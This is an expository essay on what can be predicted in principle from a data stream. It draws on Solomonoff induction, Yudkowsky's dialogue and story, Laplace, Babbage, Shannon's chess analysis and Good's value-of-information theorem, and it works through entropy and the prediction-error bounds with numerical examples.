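# What can in principle be predicted from a stream of data, judged by imagining unlimited analysis

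## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

A stream of data is predictable in principle to the extent that a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out, from those data alone, what probably comes next. The notion belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge, and uses measures from probability theory and information theory. A codebreaker or weather forecaster may fail to predict the next observation because the earlier ones contain no information about it or because nobody has found the information they contain, and better analysis can help only in the second case.

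In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to distinguish these cases. Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, wrote the dialogue in December 2015, and a colleague reposted it on the forum LessWrong in 2021. Its speakers are Ashley, a computer scientist, and Blaine, an admirer of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for predicting sequences by weighing every computable hypothesis. Blaine asks whether an ideally smart agent, given everything that had ever reached Ashley's senses as one long sequence, could predict what Ashley would see next. Ashley finds the problem very hard and perhaps unsolvable, partly because the agent had no say in where Ashley looked. Blaine answers that to find out which facts the record reflects, Ashley should picture "an entire advanced civilization pondering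 it for years" instead of a human.

Blaine gives a small example. Suppose that Ashley once read *Hamlet*, so the text is somewhere in the record, and later sees a box display the numbers 20, 15, 2, 5, 15, 18. If the letters of the alphabet are numbered from 1 to 26, these numbers spell "tobeor". An eavesdropper on the record could guess that the next number is 14, for the "n" of "not". Blaine admits that this guess doesn't take a civilisation. But it does depend on the earlier data, because an eavesdropper whose record lacked the play would have far less reason to expect 14.

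### A civilisation at work on four million bits

Yudkowsky had already described such a civilisation in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars in the galaxy begin to change brightness. Every second, a single star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that the changes appear regular only from Earth. Astronomers record the sequence of brights and dims, and nearly all the planet's brainpower goes into studying it. Nobody has a key, and the more careful thinkers doubt that it is a message.

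The analysts get their first clues by counting. Of the first 16 bits, 12 are bright. The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only 7 places, which would not happen in efficiently compressed text. After nearly five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the sequence starts to repeat approximately, and 16,384 is 512 × 32. The analysts therefore conclude that they are receiving a grid with rows of 512 cells and 32 bits per cell. The flickering stops after 256 rows, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, over roughly a month and a half.

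Neighbours within a row of this grid resemble each other more than neighbours within a column, whereas an ordinary flat picture would vary equally in both directions. After years of work, the analysts have two remaining theories. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that all change by a fixed local rule. The analysts give no credit to elaborate models fitted to the whole grid. To avoid fooling themselves, they occasionally show only the first 32 rows to gifted students who have never seen the data, and test how well the students' models predict the remaining 224.

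Ten years after the first grid a second one arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to decide between the theories. The new grid fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. Comparing the two grids shows how far the objects have moved, so physicists can start on laws of motion. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the motion changes, and physicists have to revise their laws heavily. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

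Yudkowsky chose both the message and the success of its readers, so the story can illustrate what patient analysis might look like but cannot show that it would work. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller 2018) describes a real trial on a similar scale. In April 2016 the astronomer René Heller posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook as a pretend radio message from another star. The first solutions reached him the next day, and by the deadline, about five weeks later, he had 66 correct ones, around half of them worked out independently. But Heller wanted people to succeed. The length of his message is the product of three prime numbers, 7 × 359 × 757, which points to seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels, and two of the early pages count upwards and list primes. His solvers also lived on the same planet as he did. The trial makes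 it credible that a crowd can quickly recover layout and pictures from a bare string of bits. Recovering an unknown physics from a string that nobody designed as a lesson is much harder, and Yudkowsky goes further still, claiming that a superintelligence would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

### Three analysts

Blaine calls for a civilisation with the stated aim of learning what Solomonoff induction might uncover. But the two are very different analysts. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2008, when he wrote that nothing he showed his fictional humans doing "even begins to approach the theoretical limits". There are therefore three analysts to distinguish: the lone human whom Blaine wants to replace, the civilisation, and Solomonoff induction.

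The human has one lifetime and a poor memory. Ashley notes that 1920 by 1080 video at 32 bits per pixel and 60 frames per second comes to about 4 gigabits per second, far more than a brain can learn from.

The imagined civilisation has many minds, good computers and centuries to work. It can try thousands of theories in parallel and test them on held-out data. But its resources are finite. *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry on Arbital, a now defunct website that explained mathematics and AI, estimates that clever engineering might get about 10^100 computations out of our universe.

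The unlimited analyst has unbounded computing power and memory, but no data beyond the stream. It can check every hypothesis that a computer program can express. No such analyst could exist, and the thought experiment uses it only to define the limit of what can be predicted from the stream.

A person with a pencil, a civilisation with 10^100 computations and an unlimited analyst differ in which streams they can predict. All three can continue 010101. The binary digits of pi, starting from the millionth place, look like coin flips to the person, but a civilisation that routinely compares strange data with known constants would probably recognise them. A strong cipher with a secret key of a thousand bits has about 10^301 possible keys. The civilisation cannot try them all, so the cipher's output looks like noise to it unless it finds a shortcut. The unlimited analyst can try every key and,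 once the stream is long enough to rule out the wrong ones, predict the rest. If the stream records tosses of a fair coin, none of the three can do better than give each side a probability of one half.

The word "civilisation" can obscure the difference. In the original text of Arbital's dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, Blaine asks Ashley to imagine a civilisation that runs for Graham's number of years. Graham's number is finite, but its digits would not fit into the observable universe, so a civilisation of that age has little in common with the astronomers of the story. Strictly, it is also not a hypercomputer, which Yudkowsky defined in *Hypercomputer* (2016) as an imaginary device for questions that no finite computer can settle, however large. For most purposes this distinction doesn't matter, and Arbital treats finite computations of such a size as "pragmatically equivalent" to those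 that need a hypercomputer. Here "imagined civilisation" always means one with great but physically possible resources.

### Probabilities, bits and entropy

A data stream is a sequence of observations that arrive in order, as symbols or bits. Examples include a series of brights and dims, a series of coin tosses, and the frames of a video. Predicting a stream means giving a probability to each possible next item. Someone who believes a coin is fair gives each sequence of five tosses a probability of 1/32, rather than forecasting a particular one.

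Probabilities for the next item usually come from several hypotheses at once. The prior is the probability an analyst gives a hypothesis before taking the data into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. To calculate the posteriors, the analyst multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a stream begins with 1, 0 and the analyst considers three hypotheses. The source may be a coin with an unknown bias, every bias being equally likely, a fair coin, or a device that strictly alternates, starting at random. The numbers below simplify an example that Yudkowsky gives with coloured balls in a barrel.

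| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of "1, 0" | Product | Posterior | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin of unknown bias | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fair coin | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Strict alternation | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1 |

The 1/6 in the first row is 1/2 × 1/3. The first bit is a 1 with probability 1/2. After seeing it, the analyst suspects a coin that favours 1s, so the probability of a 0 is now only 1/3. Alternation started as the least likely hypothesis but has caught up because it gave the data the highest probability. To predict the third bit, the analyst averages the last column, weighted by the posteriors, and gets a probability of 2/3 for a 1.

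Such forecasts are scored in bits. A bit here is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. An outcome to which the forecast gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise: one bit for a fair toss, five bits for a particular run of five tosses, and none for an outcome that was certain. Entropy is the average surprise to expect from the next observation, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, gave it this form. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because the surprising outcome, tails, is rare.

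Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk records the result, making an error one time in ten. Before reading the note, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the toss; after reading it, the observer has 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the note and the toss is therefore 0.53 bits. If the clerk wrote heads or tails at random, the mutual information would be zero, and no amount of analysis of the note would help the observer guess the toss. In predicting a stream, the relevant mutual information is between the past and the next observation.

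*Message Length* (2020), a LessWrong essay, works through an example that includes all of these quantities. Its protagonist intercepts a broadcast of unknown origin and examines 500 bits of it, of which 265 are ones. A fair coin could easily produce that count. But the sample also contains 19 ones in a row, 13 zeros in a row and a stretch of 17 strict alternations, so the protagonist tries models in which the probability of each bit depends on the bits just before it. On a longer sample of 10,000 bits, the best model that ignores earlier bits accumulates 9,971 bits of surprise, while one that uses the previous three bits accumulates 8,647. The difference, about 0.13 bits per observation, is an estimate of the mutual information between three successive bits and the next one. Models with longer memories reduce the surprise a little further, but they have so many adjustable numbers that stating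 them takes more bits than they save.

### What "predictable in principle" means

These terms make the opening definition exact. Something is predictable in principle, from given data, to the degree allowed by the best probabilities an unlimited analyst could assign. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the next observation under those probabilities. It may be zero, as with the digits of pi once the analyst has identified them, or a full bit, as with a fair coin toss. Most streams fall in between. Even with perfect analysis, someone who knows exactly how the nine-in-ten coin behaves, but sees only the record of past tosses, will give heads a 90 per cent probability each time and be wrong about once in ten tosses.

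Ashley has trouble with this point in Yudkowsky's dialogue. With dust specks in view and a head that may tilt at any moment, nobody could predict the exact next video frame, and Blaine agrees that thermal and quantum randomness make this impossible even in principle. The unlimited analyst instead spreads its probability over all 2^66,355,200 possible frames. It gives a large share to frames in which the box shows a 14 and the dust is in plausible places, and a tiny but nonzero share to frames in which a glowing unicorn has replaced the box. Even a very simple number sequence leaves some doubt. After 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, Blaine might put 90 per cent on 13, because a more complicated rule could start the same way and then diverge.

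More may be predictable in principle than any actual analyst has managed to predict so far. The three-place model leaves about 0.86 bits of uncertainty in each bit of the mysterious broadcast, but a commenter on *Message Length* asked what would follow if the bits were a Russian poem in binary code. A reader who discovered the code could then predict much better from the same data. Under the definition, only predictions from the given stream count. A camera filming the coin-tosser's thumb might make the tosses easier to predict, but it would add data that the stream doesn't contain.

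Unlimited computing power does not by itself determine the best probabilities, because they also depend on the prior. If the analyst in the table had begun with equal priors for the three hypotheses, the same two bits would have given a 1 in third place a probability of 77 per cent instead of 67. Both calculations are correct. Speaking of a single limit for a given stream therefore requires a reason to choose one prior over another, which Solomonoff induction is an attempt to supply.

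## Why the limit is set by unlimited computing power

To compare analysts fairly, suppose that they all start from the same prior. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley looks at the numbers 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 and predicts 47, because each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. An unlimited analyst can find this rule too, along with every other rule that fits. The same is true of any prediction that a limited reasoner can make, which leads to the following argument:

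1. A limited reasoner predicts by following some procedure, even if only by intuition. An unlimited analyst can follow the same procedure.
2. It can also compare that procedure with all the others and work out how much weight each deserves, given the data. Judged by the shared prior, its forecasts are therefore at least as good, on average, as the limited reasoner's.
3. If the unlimited analyst still cannot predict something, the cause can't be a shortage of time, memory or skill.
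4. The only other thing it lacks is data from outside the stream, so the stream does not contain the necessary information.

The argument concerns averages because anyone can be lucky. A person who correctly calls ten fair tosses in a row has beaten the unlimited analyst without having a better method. The argument also assumes that both predictors start with the same prior. Ashley points out that chimpanzees learn to fear snakes much faster than they learn to fear arbitrary shapes, so they must be born with some relevant knowledge. For a while, such an animal might predict better than an unlimited analyst that started with no knowledge of snakes. But its advantage comes from its ancestors' experience, which is data from outside the stream.

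If the imagined civilisation could work out a fact from the stream alone, the fact must be in the stream. Its failure would prove much less, because the fact might be there but take too much computation to find. An analyst with unlimited computing power would not face that constraint, so its failure would prove that the fact is not in the stream.

Nobody can consult either analyst, so these successes and failures have to be established by argument. One can show that a civilisation would succeed by describing a method that works with finite resources, as Blaine does for "tobeor". The method may use only what the stream supplies. Analysts who already knew *Hamlet* could predict the 14 even if Ashley had never read the play, so their success would not be evidence about her record. One can show that the unlimited analyst would fail by proving that the data were equally probable whatever the fact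 was, as with the clerk who writes heads or tails at random.

Neither kind of argument shows that anyone can extract the fact in practice. Extracting it might take a civilisation centuries and require computers that nobody has built. The secret key of a strong cipher, for example, may be present in the data but never be recoverable in practice.

### Laplace's intelligence and Babbage's library of air

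The best-known precursor of the unlimited analyst appears in *Essay on probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician and astronomer Laplace. He held that events seem random only because people don't know their causes. He described an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. But Laplace gave it both complete data and unlimited powers of analysis, so its success could not show which of the two a human forecaster lacks. Yudkowsky's thought experiment removes the limits on analysis and leaves the data as they are.

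Laplace's account of a comet comes closer to that experiment. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759, which was correct to within about a month. Earlier observers had recorded the comet without seeing the pattern. Halley and Clairaut had a theory of gravitation, and Clairaut did an immense amount of calculation. Laplace also quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who expected "study pursued through several ages" to reveal what was hidden about comets.

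In *On the permanent Impression of our Words and Actions on the Globe*, a chapter of a book first published in 1837, the English mathematician Charles Babbage reasoned that the motion a voice gives to the air never stops. It spreads and weakens, and in less than twenty hours it has slightly altered the path of every atom in the atmosphere. Human mathematicians can trace only a few such motions, but Babbage imagined a being whose only superhuman gift was unbounded knowledge of mathematics, which could trace them all. He therefore called the air "one vast library" of everything anyone has ever said. He added that this being would still fall far short of infinite intelligence.

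Babbage also explained how the being would infer past events from the motion of the air. It starts with the original condition of every atom and all the outside influences, and calculates what each atom should do. If an atom later departs from the calculation, some new cause must have acted, and the being traces the discrepancy back to the time and place where it began. This method requires data about every atom. A recording from one microphone would contain far less information about the air, and no amount of calculation could supply the missing measurements.

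### Poe, Shannon and unbounded solutions

A year before Babbage's book appeared, Edgar Allan Poe used Babbage's calculating machine in an argument about chess. Poe's essay of April 1836, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), is about a touring automaton that Baron Kempelen built in 1769. A figure dressed as a Turk sat at a large box and usually beat its human opponents. Poe correctly concluded, partly from watching the show, that a person was hiding inside. He noticed that the Turk rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious, as if the hidden player were too busy to work the eyes in difficult positions.

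Poe also thought he could prove his conclusion without examining the machine. He argued that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and the opponent has free will, so he concluded that only a mind could play. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley remarks that Poe had found what makes computer chess hard, the branching of moves and countermoves. Poe missed that a machine can follow a fixed rule for checking one branch after another.

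Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave such a rule. The machine lists every legal move in the current position, every reply to each, and so on until every possible game ends. Every game does end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, and by Shannon's count the longest possible game has 6,350 moves. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always chooses the best result available, to find the best moves in the current position. Shannon imagined that two players of "unlimited intellect" would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either they would agree a draw or one of them would resign.

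In practice the method is hopeless. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million of these per second would take over 10^90 years to choose its first move, but the division gives about 10^106 years. The number of variations also exceeds the 10^100 computations that, according to Arbital, our universe might allow. Shannon also mentioned another way to play perfectly, using a dictionary that lists the right move for each of about 10^43 possible positions. This was equally impractical for him, but a civilisation with 10^100 computations might be able to compile it. So even if one method needs more computation than the civilisation has, another might still let it play perfectly.

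Shannon then outlined a program that could run on a real computer. It looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position, mainly by counting pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. No computer defeated the world champion until Deep Blue did in 1997. That required both faster hardware and new programming ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

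Blaine uses this history to defend what Yudkowsky calls unbounded analysis, which means asking how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. He admits that a practical solution may come decades after an unbounded one. But he thinks someone who cannot describe even an unbounded solution is still confused about what the problem is. Unlike Shannon, Poe was in that position. The question "What does this record reveal?" is similarly vague until someone can say how an analyst with unlimited computing power would answer it.

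Shannon criticised a different part of Poe's essay. Poe had argued that a true machine would win every game, because a principle that lets a machine win one game could be extended to let it win them all. He concluded that the Turk, which sometimes lost, could not be a machine. Shannon called this a non sequitur, because a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to design than one that always wins. Poe had a point in principle, since the same search can in theory look three moves ahead or three thousand. But looking further ahead takes more computation, and an analysis that assumes unlimited computation cannot show that difference.

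### A finite search and an infinite one

Under the 2021 repost of Yudkowsky's dialogue, a commenter called gjm objected to the comparison between Shannon and Solomonoff induction. Even Shannon's exhaustive search is finite, and he could have built a machine to run his shallower one, so he did refute Poe. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation, so a sceptic about mechanical reasoning can reply that no possible technology could carry it out, which Poe could not have said about chess. Limiting the length of the programs does not help much, gjm argued, because any version powerful enough to be interesting would still exhaust the computing resources of the observable universe.

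In place of a single leap from confusion to understanding, gjm proposed a scale:

- Stage 0: no idea how to do the task.
- Stage 1: a method that needs infinite computation.
- Stage 2: a method that needs a finite but superexponentially large amount.
- Stage 3: a method that would work if the whole universe were a computer.
- Stage 4: a method that needs several orders of magnitude more computing power than people have.
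- Stage 5: a method that works with realistic resources.

The steps may be advances of similar size. Solomonoff induction moves the problem of prediction from stage 0 to stage 1, which gjm considers a smaller achievement than Shannon's. Shannon's paper described exhaustive search, a method for playing chess at about stage 2, and another method close to stage 5.

Another commenter, acgt, thought the gap was even wider, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, however long it runs. gjm replied that finite approximations exist, although nobody can tell how close a given one is. The commenter John Maxwell doubted that unbounded solutions usually resemble practical ones. For example, a program can sort a list by trying every order until it finds one that is sorted, but this teaches a programmer little about sorting efficiently. A fourth commenter answered that even this inefficient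 program shows that its author understands what sorting is.

These objections weaken Blaine's analogy more than they weaken the bounding argument. If an analyst with infinite computation cannot find a fact in the data, no finite analyst can either, so the upper bound holds. But the bound may be too high, because an infinite computation might make some predictions that no finite one could. Calling those "predictable in principle" would stretch the phrase considerably. According to Arbital, infinite cases have their own mathematical pitfalls, and reducing a problem to one that a vast finite computer could solve can be a real improvement.

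### Why more data cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

The unlimited analyst takes in the whole stream. It never expects to do worse after seeing another piece of evidence, because it could always ignore that evidence. People, however, do well by discarding most of what reaches them. In Arbital's dialogue, Ashley recalls an estimate that the retina sends 100 megabits per second, which further processing quickly cuts to about one, and she asks whether an ideal reasoner might also do better by forgetting more. Blaine replies that forgetting makes sense only when computing power is limited.

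The British statistician I. J. Good proved a result of this kind in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs the proof and the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins is different if it is based only on the fact that the champion jockey will ride than if it is based on everything the bettor knows. On the theory that Ayer was criticising, each figure is a correct measure of how far its own evidence supports a win. The puzzle is why the bettor should then prefer the figure based on more evidence.

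Good's answer was that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to win at least as much as one who uses less. The earlier example of the clerk, who misreports one fair toss in ten, shows how the proof works. Suppose a correct call wins a prize worth 1. Each entry below is the probability that the clerk writes a given note and the call is correct.

| Call | Note reads "heads" | Note reads "tails" | Total |
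|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Tails | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Someone who calls without reading the note must choose one row, and expects to win 0.50. Someone who reads it first can choose the better entry in each column, and expects 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. In general, if f(j,k) is the contribution to expected gain from choosing act j when the observation is k, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

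The left side is the value of choosing an act after seeing the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing without seeing it. Picking the best entry in each column can never give less than using the same row for every column. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the observation, as when the clerk writes at random.

Good's theorem also covers forecasts. If the "acts" are possible forecasts, and each loses one point for every bit of surprise at the outcome, then an extra observation can never raise the surprise a reasoner expects. The guarantee concerns only what the reasoner expects beforehand, so an observation can still make a particular forecast worse, as happens the one time in ten that the clerk's note is wrong.

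Torsell finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the argument as the claim that such a reasoner trusts a better-informed version of itself.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several requirements. Choosing an act must not change the probabilities of the states that determine its payoff, the reasoner must be consistent over time, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. Games often violate the first requirement. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes a game in which a player earns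 2 if neither side knows the true state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she alone learns it, because her opponent knows she has learned it and changes strategy. Wheeler also argues that free information can hurt a lone decision-maker whose beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. The unlimited analyst avoids these problems as long as it has precise probabilities and its forecasts do not affect the stream.

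Good required that the cost of "collecting and using" the evidence be small enough to ignore, but real reasoners cannot avoid such costs. Suppose that several clerks record the same toss, each independently wrong one time in ten. A reader scores 1 point for naming the result correctly and loses 0.02 for each note read. A majority of three notes is right 97.2 per cent of the time and a majority of five 99.1 per cent. The expected score is 0.88 with one note, 0.912 with three and about 0.891 with five, so someone choosing among these numbers should read three. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) reaches the same conclusion in general: when processing each signal lowers the agent's score, a rational agent stops after a fixed number. A reader of a long file may therefore have good reason to stop before reaching the page that would have changed his mind, while an analyst with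 unlimited computing power loses nothing by reading the whole file.

### Whether the ideal binds real reasoners

The effort of thinking also creates a difficulty for probability theory. The standard rules require every logical truth to have a probability of 1, a requirement known as logical omniscience. A sensible person without a computer might give each of the ten possible values of the billionth decimal digit of pi a probability of one tenth. Under the standard rules, all ten probabilities are wrong because mathematics already determines the digit. The unlimited analyst can meet the requirement for any finite calculation, but no human can. A limited reasoner can therefore learn something new from the result of a calculation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* shows how such a reasoner can gain from buying a more powerful computer, although the computer supplies no new observations.

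Philosophers disagree about how such ideals apply to people. Critics argue that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. If no human can be logically omniscient, then failing to be so is not irrational, and a theory that requires it is not a theory of human rationality. Jennifer Carr defends the ideal in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). She separates the study of pure epistemic rationality, which sets human limitations aside, from the study of standards that most people can usually meet. A person may therefore reason as well as anyone could expect and still fall short of the ideal. Carr also objects that theories that make allowances for human limitations have to say which ones excuse a reasoner, and the line between weak memory, haste and laziness may depend on context or convention.

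David Thorstad replies in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024), drawing on a tradition in cognitive science that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and information. In this tradition, what it is rational to do depends partly on a person's limits and on the time and effort that reasoning takes. This shifts much of the evaluation from a person's beliefs to the process that produced them. A quick rule of thumb may be fully rational if a more thorough inquiry wouldn't be worth the extra effort, even when the rule leads to a belief that the ideal reasoner would reject.

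The bounding argument does not depend on who is right, because it uses the ideal to measure data, not to judge people. The dispute matters when someone uses the ideal to criticize a person's reasoning. In Arbital's dialogue, Ashley mentions a crank website that set the prior probability of a Canadian invasion of the United States at about 10 per cent. She asks whether Solomonoff induction would let her tell its author that he has made a mathematical error. Blaine replies that the ideal determines a number for a given universal machine but gives no practical way to calculate it, just as reading Shannon's paper does not enable someone to play perfect chess. A defender of ideal epistemology could still say that the crank's estimate falls short of the ideal. Someone who follows Thorstad would first ask how he arrived at it and how much more effort a better inquiry would have taken.

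## Solomonoff induction, the formal version of the unlimited analyst

In the earlier example with three hypotheses about a stream of bits, the analyst started with priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A full description of the unlimited analyst needs a rule for choosing priors, and that rule has to favour some continuations of a stream over others before any data arrive. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. An observer has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and wants to know what it maps 0 to. Most people would say 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for 19^15 of them. An observer who began with equal priors for all functions would still give every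 answer a probability of 1/19. Experience with earlier puzzles wouldn't help, because the same counting argument applies to a sequence of puzzles.

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed basing the priors on the length of computer programs. The Russian mathematician Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous.

### The procedure

The unlimited analyst first chooses a universal machine, which fixes the programming language. It then proceeds as follows:

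1. List every program that takes a string of bits and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. Each program is a hypothesis about the stream.
2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ).
3. Whenever a bit arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit.
4. To predict the next bit, average the probabilities from all the programs, in proportion to their current weights.

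Let νₚ(x) be the probability that program p gives to a whole string x, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive bits. The mixture then gives x the probability

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) νₚ(x),

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Some programs run forever without returning an answer. From that point on, they contribute nothing.

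If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity. The strings "0" and "1" would have a total weight of 1, the four strings of two bits would add another 1, and so on for each longer length. The usual remedy is to require that no program be the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Under this rule the weights can never total more than 1. Each program corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program, so the program 10 occupies a quarter of the line from 0 to 1. Two programs could overlap only if one began with the other, so they all fit side by side on a line of length 1.

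The weight 2^(−ℓ) is also the probability of producing a particular program of length ℓ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from this idea and weights each hypothesis by the probability of sampling it at random. Several programs may express the same hypothesis, so its weight is the sum of their probabilities.

Some presentations use programs that print one fixed sequence instead of programs that return probabilities. A reader's comment on Arbital's dialogue explains why both versions give the same predictions. If you take a program that gives probabilities and attach the bits needed to specify what actually happened, the new program prints the stream exactly, and it is longer by about as many bits as the stream's surprise under the original program. For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, this adds about a thousand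 bits, so the weight falls by a factor of about 2^1000, the same as if the analyst had kept the fair-coin hypothesis and multiplied by 1/2 for each toss.

### What program length measures

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced the same idea independently in the 1960s. K doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run or how long a person needs to understand it, although some variants penalise running time.

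A part of something can be much more complex than the whole. A short program can print every possible book of a given length, but a program that prints only *Hamlet* has to specify which book to print. Similarly, if the digits of pi contain every finite sequence, as mathematicians suspect, they contain *Hamlet*, but the number giving its position is about as long as the play. Ashley puts the laws of physics at a few kilobytes. Describing one second of what she sees may take far more, because the program has to specify where she is in the universe and which way she is looking.

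Blaine uses this measure to correct a mistaken use of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. When astronomers first suggested that some hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, some people objected that this added a huge number of stars to the universe. But a program that already contains the laws governing stars doesn't need extra lines for each additional star unless the hypothesis requires each star to be in an exact position.

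### A limit on total error

A forecaster who gives an outcome probability p can encode that outcome in about −log₂ p bits, so the forecaster's total surprise is also the length of a compressed record of the data. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. A code with shorter codewords for likelier winners takes 2 bits per race on average, compared with 3 bits if all eight codewords are the same length. Someone with mistaken odds would choose a less suitable code and need more than 2 bits on average, and the extra bits are the excess code length.

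Suppose that a stream comes from a computable source μ, such as a coin with a bias that some program can calculate. The shortest program for μ has K(μ) bits. The total excess of the mixture then has a limit:

1. M(x) is a sum in which no term is negative, and one of the terms is 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Therefore M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).
2. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).
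3. The left side is the mixture's total surprise at x. On the right, −log₂ μ(x) is the total surprise of someone who knew the source from the start. The mixture's excess is therefore at most K(μ) bits for every x, and so also on average.

The limit does not grow with the length of the stream. If a source has a 1,000-bit description, the analyst's excess surprise over a billion bits averages at most a millionth of a bit per observation. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the same limit applies against every rival predictor, even one that no computer could run, because no predictor can beat the true probabilities on average.

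A similar limit applies to the squared error of the probabilities. Let aₜ be the true probability that bit number t is a 1, given the bits before it, and let mₜ be the mixture's probability. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the expected excess surprise at that step is at least (2 / ln 2)(aₜ − mₜ)² bits. Adding up the steps gives

Σₜ E[(aₜ − mₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ),

where E stands for the average over the streams that the source might produce. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the forecast can be wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps on average, even in an infinite stream. The inequality leaves open when those steps occur.

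A mixture of only three hypotheses shows how this works. "All ones" and "alternating, starting with 1" each have a weight of 1/4, and "fair coin" has a weight of 1/2. The stream is five ones.

| Ones seen so far | Probability the mixture gave the latest one | Total surprise in bits | Posterior of "all ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
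| 4 | 9/10 | 1.83 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 17/18 | 1.91 | 0.94 |

The second 1 rules out alternation. After five 1s, "all ones" still has its original weight of 1/4, while the weight of "fair coin" has shrunk to 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/64, so the posterior probability of "all ones" is 16/17. If the 1s continue forever, the total surprise will approach but never exceed 2 bits, which is −log₂ of the 1/4 prior for "all ones".

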